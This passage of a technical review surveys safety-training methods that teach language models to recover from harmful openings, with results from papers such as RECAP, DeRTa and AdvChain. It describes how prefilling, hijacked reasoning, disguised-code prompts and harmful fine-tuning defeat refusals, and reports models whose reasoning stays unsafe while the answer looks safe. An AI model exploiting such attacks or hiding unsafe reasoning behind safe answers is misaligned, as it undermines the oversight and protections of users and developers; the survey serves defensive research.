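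A score also carries much less information than an expert's label. DAgger's expert supplies the right action even if the learner would never have found it, whereas RL can only reinforce recoveries that the model samples. If a model recovers from some prefix 1% of the time, about 15% of its groups of 16 rollouts will contain a recovery. If it recovers 0.1% of the time, fewer than 2% of the groups will. Similarly, Zhang, Gai and colleagues' theoretical guarantee for online training weakens as the starting model gives good answers less probability.

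The other substitute, the instructed copy in self-distillation, is closer to DAgger's expert because it scores every token. But a teacher's scores can be unreliable on text that it would rarely generate. Zhang, Gai and colleagues trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter student on its own rollouts with two different 7-billion-parameter teachers. One teacher raised the student's average score on competition mathematics from 25.0% to 32.8%, while the other raised it only to 27.1%. The problem is harder in safety training when the student is already well into a harmful answer. If the instructed copy would also continue that answer, its corrections teach the student very little about how to recover.

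With either substitute, the prefixes still come from the current model. The bounds assume that the model will see the same kind of prefixes in use, which is false when an attacker writes the opening. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026), He, Jiang and colleagues cite Ross and colleagues for the principle that a learner should train on the states where it fails. But they also add stored openings from an earlier, misbehaving version of the model, because they hypothesize that lasting recovery requires a wider range of states than on-policy training visits.

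## Fixed demonstrations of recovery

No expert can label every prefix, but developers can write some corrections in advance, and they have mostly done so in two ways. An *expert reflection* is a demonstration in which a person or a stronger model makes an error, notices it and corrects it. An *adversarial prefix* is a harmful or misleading opening that developers place in the model's output. In this kind of training, they follow it with a written correction. The loss normally covers only the correction, so the model is trained to recover from the opening but not to produce it.

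Both are static data, but unlike a collection of clean refusals, they include prefixes that already contain errors. The model being trained usually didn't make those errors, so it might learn to correct them and still fail to correct its own.

### Refusals only a few tokens deep

Training on adversarial prefixes was a response to a weakness in the chat models of 2023 and 2024. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that safety training had mostly changed the first few tokens of those models' answers. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of 330 harmful requests. When they started the answers of the base model, which had no safety training, with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. A model learns from ordinary text how to continue a refusal, so safety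 training could get most of its effect just by making the opening words more likely.

To see why this is fragile, suppose a model begins its answer to a dangerous question with "Sure" once in a thousand times, and gives harmful instructions in 90% of those answers. Only 0.09% of all answers are then harmful because of that opening, so the model looks safe in testing. But an attacker who can make the answer start with "Sure" succeeds 90% of the time. Llama-2-7B-Chat behaved somewhat similarly. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer, the model continued with harmful content for 42% of requests, and when they supplied 40 tokens, it did so for 57%.

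Newer models also almost never refused unless they did so at the start of a response. *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (2024) found that when Llama-3-8B-Instruct was under attack, 478 of its 480 refusals began within the first five tokens.

Qi and colleagues trace the problem to both SFT and RL. People who write SFT demonstrations don't naturally start explaining how to build a bomb and then refuse. In RL the model writes the training text, but once it opens nearly every answer with a refusal, it rarely produces a harmful opening, so training rarely penalizes what it would write after one. This poses a problem for the argument for on-policy data, because an attacker can supply the openings that the model rarely produces.

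### Joining a harmful opening to a refusal

Their remedy was to build the missing examples artificially. Each one starts from a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$:

1. Draw a length $k$. Half the time it is 0, and otherwise it is a random whole number from 1 to 100.
2. Place the first $k$ tokens of $h$ in the model's output.
3. Add the refusal $r$ straight afterwards, even in the middle of a sentence.
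4. Compute the loss on $r$ alone.

With harmless requests $x'$ and ordinary answers $y'$ mixed in, the full loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] - (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')\big]$$

where $\alpha$ was 0.2. The harmful opening appears only behind the conditioning bar, so training never directly raises its probability. The ordinary answers came from Llama-2-7B-Chat itself, to hold its normal behavior in place.

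Training with only 256 harmful requests reduced the success rate of prefilling from 42.1% to 2.8% for 5-token openings and from 57.0% to 4.5% for 40-token ones. The success rate of suffixes that an algorithm had optimized to make the model comply fell from 36.5% to 18.4%. The model's win rate on a general helpfulness test fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

The test openings came from a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5-Turbo, so the prefilling results show recovery from another model's text, at depths that the training had covered. In a different test, the model wrote every token itself while Qi and colleagues varied the sampling settings until it produced something harmful. The attack's success rate fell from 54.9% to 11.3% on the same 330 requests. However, half of the training examples had no harmful opening, so the model may simply have become better at refusing from the start.

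Each of these examples contains a single switch from harmful text to refusal. DeRTa (Decoupled Refusal Training), the method that *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* introduces, keeps this loss and adds a term that calls for the word "sorry" at every position in the harmful answer:

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{|h|} \log \pi_\theta(\text{sorry} \mid x, h_{<t})$$

A harmful answer of 200 tokens now gives the model 200 chances to learn the switch, but these are hardly separate situations, because each prefix is the previous one plus a token. The extra term trains the model at more points in the same harmful answers without adding new ones.

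Even so, it seems to help. The DeRTa experiments used 3,000 harmful instructions, with safe answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo and harmful ones from a Llama-3-8B-Instruct model that the researchers had trained to misbehave. On Llama-3-70B, the average success rate of six kinds of attack was 70.6% after ordinary refusal training and 8.8% after DeRTa. An attack that strips out the chat formatting, so that the request reads like a document to complete, succeeded 4.0% of the time against DeRTa and 25.0% of the time against training on Qi and colleagues' recovery examples. Another attack, which disguises the request as code, succeeded 21.5% of the time against DeRTa and at least 73.0% of the time against each rival training method.

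(Recovery examples are not the only way to get refusals deeper into an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard DPO with a version that trains in stages. Between tokens 20 and 100 of unsafe answers from a fixed test set, staged training suppressed the unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly, averaged over three models.)

### A token for starting again

A refusal halfway through an answer still leaves the user with the harmful first half. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) therefore gave the model a special reset token. When the model produces this token, the software shows the user only what follows it. The earlier text stays in the model's context, so it can still influence the replacement.

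Training has two stages. For SFT, a guard model checks random openings of an unsafe answer until it finds one that already counts as unsafe. The loss then covers the reset token and a safe answer, but not the opening. The second stage is DPO with two kinds of preference pair:

- after an unsafe opening, resetting and answering safely beats finishing the unsafe answer
- after a safe opening, finishing the safe answer beats resetting and answering unsafely

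In both cases the chosen and rejected texts share an opening. If $p$ is that opening and $c$ and $d$ are the chosen and rejected continuations, the comparison inside the DPO loss becomes

$$\Delta(p\,c) - \Delta(p\,d) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(c \mid x, p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(c \mid x, p)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(d \mid x, p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(d \mid x, p)}$$

The probability of $p$ cancels out, so DPO compares only what the model does after $p$. This gives the same protection as masking the opening in SFT.

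SFT alone barely worked. Llama-3-8B used the reset token in 0.2% of its answers to 1,033 safety prompts, while 4.8% of its final answers were unsafe. Even if every reset replaced an unsafe answer with a safe one, the model corrected only about 4% of its unsafe answers. The same calculation gives at most 21% for Gemma-2-2B. The models may not have learned to use the new token from 1,367 safety examples, since they also rarely reset under outside attacks and gained little protection from them. The results therefore don't establish that practice on supplied errors fails to transfer to a model's own errors. Zhang, Chi and colleagues also started from base models, whereas Qi and colleagues had started from a chat model that had already been trained to refuse.

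After DPO, Llama reset in 49.9% of its answers and Gemma in 60.6%. Unsafe answers fell from 5.2% with ordinary DPO to 1.5% for Llama, and from 10.8% to 6.1% for Gemma. Many of the resets must have been unnecessary, since the models trained with ordinary DPO gave unsafe answers far less often than these models reset. None of the preference pairs discourages a model from abandoning one safe answer for another. Resetting added about a second of waiting on safety prompts, and the models almost never reset on ordinary ones.

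Discarding a long, useful answer because of one bad sentence is wasteful. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) describes BSAFE, which can go back to any point and replace only the faulty passage. Training still uses prepared examples, in which one model writes the conversations and another marks the violations. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) replaces the rewritten passage with a token that specifies how far to go back, and moves training to RL.

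### Reasoning that goes wrong on purpose

Safety data for reasoning models has to show how to think as well as what to answer. Two widely used datasets, SafeChain and STAR-1, contain only reasoning that is safe throughout. For SafeChain, a powerful model wrote several responses to each prompt, and a safety classifier filtered them. For STAR-1's 1,000 examples, DeepSeek-R1 reasoned about each request with a safety policy in its prompt, and the reasoning was then checked for safety. Both datasets therefore give a student model many examples of avoiding errors but few, if any, of recovering from them.

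(A third dataset, UnsafeChain, picks prompts on which a base model failed to refuse. It then rewrites the failed responses into safe demonstrations, so the model's errors determine which prompts appear but are missing from the text.)

In *AdvChain*, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2025) blame data of this kind for what they call a snowball effect. They rated each reasoning step from 1 (safe) to 5 (harmful) in answers by a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model before and after STAR-1 training. The average began below 1.5 and often passed 4 by the end. This is weaker evidence of compounding than it sounds, because they looked only at chains that started safely and ended in a harmful answer, so the rating was bound to rise somewhere.

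Their remedy is a set of 1,000 expert reflections. For 800 of them, a teacher model takes a safe chain of reasoning from STAR-1 and, at some natural point, inserts a "temptation", a passage that begins to justify helping with the harmful request. The teacher then writes a correction that identifies the danger, and the original safe reasoning resumes. The other 200 use harmless requests. Each contains a brief decision to refuse, a correction that identifies the false alarm, and then help with the request.

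Unlike the adversarial-prefix methods, AdvChain computes the loss over the whole chain, including the inserted error. SFT therefore raises the probability of both the temptation and the correction. A model could in principle learn to produce temptations more often than it learns to correct them, though the results don't suggest that this happened. The following results are percentages for the 7-billion-parameter model, and lower is better.

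| Training data | Harmful answers, HarmBench | Harmful answers, adversarial WildJailbreak | Harmful answers after hijacked reasoning | Refusals of harmless prompts, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 51.0 | 26.0 | 74.7 | 16.8 |
| SafeChain, 1,000 examples | 38.0 | 24.0 | 44.0 | 28.8 |
| STAR-1, 1,000 examples | 8.0 | 17.3 | 54.7 | 42.0 |
| AdvChain, 1,000 examples | 4.5 | 9.0 | 9.3 | 18.0 |
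| RealSafe-R1, 15,000 examples | 2.0 | 4.8 | 14.7 | 66.4 |

The comparison with STAR-1 is the most informative, because AdvChain takes its harmful prompts and most of its safe reasoning from that dataset. Adding errors and corrections to nearly the same material made a large difference, at least for this model. The lower refusal rate on harmless prompts is harder to attribute to recovery training, since the 200 harmless examples would probably have reduced refusals even if they had contained no false alarms.

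The hijacking results also call for some caution, because Zhu and colleagues made the test in much the same way as AdvChain's training data. They had a strong teacher insert a turn towards compliance into 150 safe chains from the original model. Only the AdvChain models had been trained on this kind of error. The advantage was also much smaller with Qwen3-4B, where 8.7% of hijackings succeeded against AdvChain and 12.7% against STAR-1, a difference of six attacks out of 150. On HarmBench, STAR-1 did slightly better, at 2.5% against 4.0%. Clean demonstrations may be enough for plain requests if the model is already fairly good at refusing.

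### Covering more text by starting in pretraining

A thousand reflections cover very few situations. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) produces vastly more by adding them to pretraining documents. Its method, Safety Reflection Pretraining, divides each document into segments of up to about 100 words. After each segment, a small guard model inserts a verdict of either "Safe" or "Unsafe" with a category. An unsafe verdict comes with an end-of-text token, so a model that learns the pattern stops generating as soon as it labels its own text unsafe.

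These reflections are much simpler than AdvChain's. They contain no argument or repair, and the model "recovers" only by stopping. But the model trains on hundreds of millions of them, because the 100 billion tokens of educational web text include a verdict on the preceding text at least every few hundred tokens. The later SFT data uses the same format and adds a verdict on the user's prompt at the start of the answer.

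Some evidence suggests that a model mostly needs a prompt to check its answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that signs of harm in models' internal states become easier to detect as an unsafe answer gets longer. However, the signal is strong only when the tokens that normally introduce the assistant's turn are inserted, and it is much weaker at the tokens of the answer itself. If the model already recognizes the harm, a demonstration mainly has to teach it to act on that recognition.

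Li and colleagues compared their 1.7-billion-parameter model, which was trained on verdicts during pretraining, with one trained on them only in post-training. Their model recognized 91.2% of unsafe responses, compared with 80.4% for the other, but a slightly smaller share of its unsafe verdicts were correct (94.9% compared with 97.8%). It was also less likely to stop giving verdicts under attack. These results support the idea that wider coverage helps, but the model was trained on far more verdicts as well as more varied text, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. The gap in recognition narrowed as models grew from 135 million to 4 billion parameters.

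They also built an artificial medical world in which the only harmful statements are those naming the drug that causes a given injury. Removing all such statements from the pretraining data did not stop small models from working them out. After filtering, attacks that supplied the opening words of a response still succeeded 30.6% of the time, and harmful requests succeeded 43.2% of the time after the model was fine-tuned on harmless data. Adding regular verdicts to the same filtered data reduced these rates to 7.6% and 2.2%. Removing every mention of an injury was even safer, but accuracy on harmless questions fell to 53.9%, compared with 75.0% for the model with verdicts. Safe text alone therefore didn't guarantee safe behavior, which is a reason not to rely on clean demonstrations, regardless of who writes them.

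The method works less well when its developer no longer controls the model. After deliberately harmful fine-tuning, attacks succeeded 7.0% of the time if the developer could mix about 30 of its own examples into the customer's fine-tuning data and make the model start each answer with a verdict. Without those two measures, attacks succeeded 79.5% of the time. Later training could therefore remove behavior learned from even hundreds of millions of static reflections.

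### Reflections renewed in rounds

Another option is to keep the dataset small but replace its contents as the model improves. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *STAR-S*, do this with the corrections while keeping the original errors. (Despite the name, STAR-S has no connection to the STAR-1 dataset.) Each round goes as follows:

1. The original model has answered each request without any safety rules, and a piece of its reasoning becomes the flawed opening. Some openings are empty.
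2. The latest model receives the request, a set of safety and helpfulness rules, and the flawed opening, and continues from there.
3. If it fails to refuse a harmful request, it tries again with a hint that the request is harmful and that the opening may be flawed.
4. A guard model keeps the refusals of harmful requests and the helpful answers to harmless ones.
5. SFT trains the *original* model on the remaining texts, without the rules and with no loss on the flawed opening. The result becomes the latest model for the next round.

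This method is hard to classify as either on-policy or static. Because every round restarts from the original model, the flawed openings come from the model being trained, at least at the first update. The corrections come from a more advanced version with rules in its prompt, and both the openings and the corrections stay fixed until the round ends. As training takes effect, the model presumably writes different flawed openings, which the dataset never includes. RL from stored prefixes, by contrast, lets the model try new continuations throughout training.

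Wu and colleagues tested two 14-billion-parameter reasoning models on six jailbreak benchmarks. Safety improved with each round of training. After two rounds, the share of safe answers had risen from 21.9% to 93.6% for a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and from 20.8% to 95.8% for Qwen3-14B. Leaving out either the hints or the flawed openings made the results worse, which suggests that practice on errors helps beyond practice on good reasoning alone.

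Their other comparisons give less support to the idea that a model learns best from its own text. One baseline used only a single round of reasoning from the original model, with the safety rules in its prompt. It reached 81.1% on the first model and 87.4% on Qwen3-14B. SFT on reasoning from three much larger models, with the same rules, reached 87.4% to 92.9% on the first model and 87.2% to 91.5% on the second. The larger models' reasoning therefore gave better results than the model's own single-round reasoning in five of six comparisons. STAR-S scored higher than all of these baselines, but it led the best teacher's data by only 0.6 points on the first model. The distilled data had no repeated rounds, so it isn't clear how much of that lead would remain if a strong teacher also wrote corrections to the student's errors.

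### From supplied errors to the model's own

In most of these safety tests, the model being tested did not write the error. The clearest evidence on whether correction carries over to a model's own errors comes from mathematics. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) gave Gemini 1.5 Flash math problems, then told it that its solution might contain an error, without saying whether it did, and asked for a second attempt. Before self-correction training, accuracy fell from 52.6% on the first attempt to 41.4% on the second.

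They then paired each of the model's wrong solutions with a correct solution to the same problem and used the pairs for SFT. Accuracy now rose between attempts, from 52.4% to 54.2%, but nearly all of the benefit came from leaving correct solutions alone. Training reduced the share of problems that the model changed from right to wrong from 15.8% to 3.6%, but raised the share that it changed from wrong to right only from 4.6% to 5.4%. When they added pairs in which both solutions were correct, the model changed no answers from wrong to right or from right to wrong on its second attempt.

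The most important experiment changed only the source of the first attempt. During SFT, Kumar and colleagues regularly tested how well the model corrected solutions written by the original model and solutions it had just written itself. The model kept getting better at correcting the original model's errors, on new problems as well as training problems, but it got substantially worse at correcting its own current errors.

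Researchers studying exposure bias looked for this mismatch in ordinary text and mostly failed to find it. Harder remaining errors probably explain little of the result, because the model's accuracy on first attempts had barely changed. The fixed errors no longer matched the model's own, even though the same model had written them before training. On a programming test with ready-made faulty code, SFT on fixed pairs did nearly as well as the RL method described next, but it made the model worse at correcting its own programs.

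Kumar and colleagues' own method, SCoRe, uses RL on pairs of attempts that the current model writes. Its first stage trains the second attempt while keeping the first close to the original model's. The second stage trains both and adds a bonus for improving from the first to the second. They added the bonus because, even when trained on its own samples, a model rewarded only for a correct final answer learned to do its best on the first attempt and then change little or nothing. Before SCoRe, the second attempt was 11.2 points less accurate than the first. Afterward it was about 4.4 points more accurate, so most of the 15.6-point gain came from eliminating the original drop.

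*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) keeps the error the same and changes only where it appears. Models often corrected a mistake in the user's message but missed the identical mistake in their own output. Because the test inserted the mistake in both cases, the result concerns text that looks like the model's own because of its position, not errors that the model would naturally make. This is similar to prefilling. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake removed most of the failures, which suggests that the models could find the error but didn't check for it.

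Many reasoning models developed since Kumar and colleagues ran their experiments already reflect on their own work. Wu and colleagues cite findings that large-scale RL produces this reflection without any demonstrations, that it can appear as early as pretraining, and that flawed openings can trigger it. Training on a fixed set of corrections therefore often means redirecting an existing habit towards safety, which should be easier than creating one.

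There are also good reasons not to apply the results in mathematics directly to safety. To correct a wrong solution, a model has to find a subtle error and then solve a problem it has just failed to solve. To recover from a harmful answer, it only has to recognize harm that is often obvious and then stop, which it can do after any prefix. Zhang, Chi and colleagues similarly warn that resetting may work less well for reasoning errors than for unsafe text. On the other hand, jailbreaks are more or less designed to keep the model from noticing its mistake, while mathematics problems are not.

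Their attack results are a partial safety counterpart to Kumar and colleagues' comparison. When an attacker supplied the opening, the models with a reset token used it in 93–99% of answers, and 3–12% of attacks succeeded. Two other attacks worked through the prompt, so the models had to write any harmful opening themselves. Under these attacks, they reset in only 24–85% of answers, and 17–60% of attacks succeeded. Some answers without a reset probably never turned unsafe, but the higher success rates show that many others were failures to recover. This is consistent with the idea that learning to recover from supplied openings only partly carries over to openings the model writes itself. However, the prompts also differed, and Zhang, Chi and colleagues suspect that the unfamiliar prompts caused the failures. A cleaner test would keep the attack prompt fixed and change only who wrote the opening.

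## Reinforcement learning from other models' unsafe reasoning

A written demonstration of recovery supplies both an error and its correction, whereas with RL, developers can supply just the error and let the model find the correction by trying several continuations and learning from the ones that end well. Peng, Smith and colleagues (2025) take this approach with RECAP in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*. They collect flawed reasoning from another model before training starts. During training, the current model continues from that reasoning, and a reward scores each answer.

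### Models follow the reasoning they start from

The idea came from a prefilling experiment. Peng and colleagues took the first 200 words of one model's reasoning about each of StrongReject's 313 harmful requests, placed them at the start of another model's reasoning, and let that model continue. Most of the models were DSQwen and DSLlama models, which are Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of its R1 model. The openings came from the least safe of these, DSQwen-1.5B, and the safest, DSQwen-32B. The table gives the percentage of final answers that GPT-4o judged safe.

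| Model | No supplied opening | Opening from DSQwen-1.5B | Opening from DSQwen-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSQwen-1.5B | 14.0 | 13.3 | 51.1 |
| DSQwen-7B | about 36 | 20.8 | 63.6 |
| DSLlama-8B | 57.8 | 45.1 | 71.2 |
| DSQwen-14B | 67.8 | 47.6 | 69.3 |
| DSQwen-32B | 72.2 | 35.1 | 74.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | about 95 | 76.7 | 84.4 |

(The two approximate figures follow from the percentage changes that Peng and colleagues report.)

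Larger models were not more resistant to other models' openings. DSQwen-32B gave fewer than half as many safe answers when it continued from the small model's openings, a bigger drop than in either of the mid-sized models. Qwen3-4B-Thinking was safer than both source models to begin with, and openings from either one made it less safe, so models seem to move towards the behavior of whichever model wrote the opening. As expected, the two source models hardly changed when they continued from their own openings.

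Peng and colleagues report that the safer model's reasoning raised the other DeepSeek models' scores by 91.7% on average. This figure is a mean of relative changes, and it is high largely because the smallest model went from 14% to 51%. In absolute terms, the average score rose by about 20 points, and DSQwen-14B gained less than 2.

DSQwen-32B also picked up other habits from the models that supplied the openings. Its accuracy on a mathematics test fell from 89.8% to 82.8% after training with openings from DSQwen-1.5B. Its rate of helpful answers to XSTest's harmless prompts fell from 97.2% to 88.0% after training with openings from Qwen3-4B, which refuses more often.

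### How RECAP trains

RECAP turns this weakness into practice material:

1. DSQwen-7B writes five chains of reasoning for each harmful prompt. A guard model picks out an unsafe one or, if it accepts all five, the one it considers least likely to be safe.
2. A copy of DSQwen-7B that refuses too much, because its developers fine-tuned it on the safety part of STAR-1, writes over-cautious reasoning for harmless prompts.
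3. The developers cut each chain to its first 500 words and attach these prefixes to half of the safety prompts. The other half get no prefix, and neither do any mathematics prompts.
4. During training, the current model writes 16 rollouts per prompt, continuing from the prefix if there is one.
5. A reward scores the final answers. Harmful prompts get a continuous safety score from a guard model, harmless ones get 0, 0.5 or 1 for helpfulness, and mathematics answers are either right or wrong.
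6. A DAPO update changes the probabilities of the tokens that the model wrote itself.

The main experiments made one pass over 5,000 prompts: 1,000 harmful, 1,000 harmless but easily mistaken for harmful, and 3,000 mathematical. (Zhang and colleagues kept the same share of prefixes and a length of 500 when they rebuilt RECAP.)

If the prefix is $k$ tokens long, with $k = 0$ for an untreated prompt, training maximizes

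$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\sum_{i}(|y_i|-k)}\ \sum_{i=1}^{16}\ \sum_{t=k+1}^{|y_i|}\min\Big(\rho_{i,t}\,\hat{A}_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,0.8,\,1.28)\,\hat{A}_i\Big)\right]$$

Here $y_i$ is a rollout including its prefix, $\hat{A}_i$ is the group advantage from the first section, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the ratio of a token's current probability to its probability at sampling time. The inner sum starts after the prefix, which masks the unsafe opening as the SFT methods do.

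All 16 rollouts start from the same flawed text, so their scores differ only because of what the model writes next. A rollout that follows an unsafe prefix to its conclusion produces harmful instructions and gets a low score. A rollout that abandons the unsafe reasoning and refuses scores higher, so the update reinforces that behavior. On a harmless prompt, the prefix leans towards refusal, so the model has to abandon that reasoning and help.

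The prefix also keeps easy prompts useful for training. After ordinary DAPO training, DSLlama-8B answered 96.8% of StrongReject's requests safely, but only 79.2% when given an unsafe prefix. The model learns almost nothing from a group of responses that are all safe. If every prompt had these odds, about 60% of groups of 16 responses would be entirely safe without a prefix, compared with about 2% with one. Real prompts vary in difficulty, so the true difference is probably smaller.

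Because the prefix in this data always suggests the wrong response, a model could do well on the treated prompts by reversing whatever the prefix suggests, without judging the request. This shortcut would not help with the untreated half, which is presumably one reason to leave those prompts untreated.

### Results against training on the model's own text

Peng and colleagues compared RECAP with SFT and plain DAPO on the same prompts, and with SFT on STAR-1. The results below are for DSLlama-8B, averaged over three runs. Fortress contains 500 expert-written adversarial prompts about national security and public safety. Higher is better in every column, and the XSTest column gives the percentage of helpful answers.

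| Training | StrongReject | StrongReject with unsafe openings | WildJailbreak | Fortress | XSTest | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 45.1 | 24.4 | 60.8 | 90.4 | 81.0 |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 77.0 | 59.4 | 75.5 | 78.5 | 78.4 | 81.8 |
| SFT, same prompts | 73.5 | 57.5 | 71.6 | 74.3 | 80.0 | 81.9 |
| DAPO, same prompts | 96.8 | 79.2 | 72.9 | 68.9 | 78.0 | 82.2 |
| RECAP | 99.7 | 98.7 | 88.8 | 86.8 | 91.9 | 83.6 |

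DAPO alone, the fully on-policy method here, did far better than SFT on plain harmful requests. On jailbreaks, it was only 1.3 points better than SFT on WildJailbreak and 5.4 points worse on Fortress. STAR-1's static examples beat DAPO on both jailbreak benchmarks. The large improvement on jailbreaks came only with RECAP, in which the model also practised on another model's errors.

This fits Qi and colleagues' observation that a model that has learned to refuse at once rarely produces the harmful openings it would need to train on. It conflicts with the simplest version of the coverage argument, that sampling from the current model is enough to find the errors that matter.

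DSQwen-14B showed a similar pattern. Its WildJailbreak scores were 70.0% after SFT, 77.6% after DAPO and 91.7% after RECAP. Peng and colleagues report a 21.0% advantage over DAPO on jailbreaks, which is again a relative figure. Averaged over both models and both jailbreak tests, the gain is about 15 points. RECAP still did better when they replaced DAPO with GRPO and when they replaced the continuous safety score with a yes-or-no label. Three human annotators agreed with the automatic judges on a sample of 250 answers, rating 92.8% of RECAP's and 82.0% of DAPO's as safe.

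RECAP's advantage on over-refusal looks less certain. Plain DAPO gave helpful answers to 78.0% of XSTest prompts in the main experiment, but to 89.2% with yes-or-no safety labels and 90.4% in a run without mathematics prompts. On DSQwen-14B, RECAP and DAPO tied at 96.8%. Still, RECAP seems to avoid the usual increase in refusals.

RECAP doesn't appear to reduce mathematical ability either. In separate runs with three random seeds, DSLlama-8B averaged 84.3% on MATH500 after RECAP and 83.1% after DAPO, with standard deviations of about 0.7. The gap on the AIME 2024 competition was larger, 72.2% against 64.5%, but that test has only 30 problems. Peng and colleagues don't claim that the prefixes caused the improvement.

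The RECAP paper also compares its method with the reset-token method of Zhang, Chi and colleagues, which trains on fixed corrections after unsafe openings. On StrongReject requests with unsafe openings, DSLlama-8B answered safely 67.5% of the time with the reset method and 98.7% with RECAP. The reset method scored 74.0% on WildJailbreak. This comparison comes closest to testing who should write the correction, but the two methods also differ in their training algorithm and in the use of a reset token.

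Peng and colleagues also prove a lower bound on RECAP's advantage over plain DAPO after $T$ updates:

$$\Delta_T \;\ge\; \beta\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(\gamma_t-\varepsilon_t-\zeta_t\big) - O(\epsilon)$$

The weight $\beta$ is the share of the evaluation that uses supplied openings. In one update, $\gamma_t$ is RECAP's progress on prompts with these openings, and $\zeta_t$ is the progress that plain DAPO makes on them incidentally. The term $\varepsilon_t$ covers errors in the update, and the final term collects smaller errors. With $\beta = 0$, the guaranteed advantage disappears. The proof assumes that RECAP roughly keeps up with DAPO on ordinary prompts, so it can't explain why RECAP does better on them. $\zeta_t$ is also expected to be close to zero, yet plain DAPO raised DSLlama-8B's score after unsafe openings from 45.1% to 79.2% without training on one.

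### How many prefixes, how long, and how bad

To find out which features of the prefixes mattered, Peng and colleagues retrained DSLlama-8B on the 2,000 safety prompts alone and attached prefixes only to the harmful ones.

| Setting | StrongReject with unsafe openings | WildJailbreak | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prefixes | 87.5 | 69.2 | 90.4 |
| 25% of harmful prompts | 95.2 | 67.2 | 96.0 |
| 50% | 96.5 | 79.3 | 92.0 |
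| 75% | 96.8 | 85.8 | 91.2 |
| 100% | 97.4 | 80.4 | 89.8 |
| 100 words | 93.0 | 73.9 | 92.4 |
| 300 words | 96.8 | 79.5 | 92.0 |
| 500 words | 98.4 | 83.7 | 91.2 |
| 700 words | 97.1 | 80.6 | 86.8 |

They write that every share of prefixes beat plain DAPO on jailbreaks, but at 25% the WildJailbreak score was 2 points below plain DAPO's. They chose 50% as the best compromise between safety and helpfulness. The default settings are half of the prompts and 500 words, so the 50% row and the 500-word row seem to describe the same set-up. Their WildJailbreak scores differ by 4.4 points, so small differences deserve little weight.

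In the 25% row, a few prefixes were enough to make the model recover from supplied openings, but they did not improve its resistance to jailbreaks where it writes all of its own reasoning. Recovery came first in the main training runs too. RECAP became nearly perfect on supplied openings within a few hundred updates, while on WildJailbreak it trailed plain DAPO at first and overtook it later. Recovering from a supplied error and resisting an ordinary jailbreak are therefore at least partly separate skills, and the second takes more training.

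After RECAP training, DSQwen-14B wrote only about 260 tokens of reasoning in total on StrongReject, so a 500-word prefix takes the model much further into unsafe reasoning than it would usually get before answering. Training on these unlikely situations helped up to a point, but Peng and colleagues suspect that at 700 words the model starts to rely on the supplied reasoning.

The strongest effect came from the content of the prefix. With unsafe openings from DSQwen-1.5B, the model scored 89.5% on WildJailbreak, compared with 63.4% without prefixes. With safe openings from STAR-1 on the same prompts, it scored 33.9%, not far above the untrained model's 24.4%. Peng and colleagues explain that a model can earn a high score by simply continuing safe reasoning, so it learns neither to start well nor to correct itself. (The size of the drop is still surprising if half of the harmful prompts had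 no prefix, since those should have given the model ordinary practice.)

### A safe answer after unsafe reasoning

RECAP rewards only the final answer, so the model could keep reasoning towards harm and switch to a safe response only when it starts to answer. In *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) retrained RECAP with shorter prefixes and checked the reasoning and the answer separately.

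An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-distilled Qwen3 model gave safe answers 99.4% of the time after unsafe openings. Only 57.8% of its chains of reasoning contained a sentence that recognized the harm and turned away from it, up from 53.4% before training, though some of the other chains were harmless without such a sentence. By the paper's combined measure, reasoning and answer disagreed in 29% of cases. Since almost every answer was safe, nearly all of these cases must have been unsafe reasoning followed by a safe answer. For DSQwen-14B, the share of chains that recognized the harm rose much more, from 32.9% to 70.9%, but reasoning and answer still disagreed in 19% of cases.

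One of Peng and colleagues' own attacks provides similar evidence. They replaced the entire chain of reasoning with unsafe text, so that the model had to answer immediately. DSLlama-8B still answered safely 98.1% of the time after RECAP, compared with 70.3% after DAPO. This robustness is excellent, but it also means that the model can answer safely without any safe reasoning beforehand.

Zhou and colleagues changed the reward to cover the reasoning as well:

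$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\,R_{\text{reasoning}}\cdot\Big(1-\frac{k^*}{N}\Big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,R_{\text{answer}}$$

where $k^*$ is the position of the first of the $N$ sentences that recognizes the harm and acts on it, counting from zero. If no sentence does, the first term is zero. On the 8-billion-parameter model this raised the share of reasoning that recognized the harm to 75.1%, while safe answers fell slightly to 97.4%. The reward pays for early recognition, so a model might learn to produce the right sentence early without it having much influence on the rest. Zhou and colleagues themselves cite evidence that reasoning can become obfuscated under this kind of pressure.

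### Does it matter whose errors they are?

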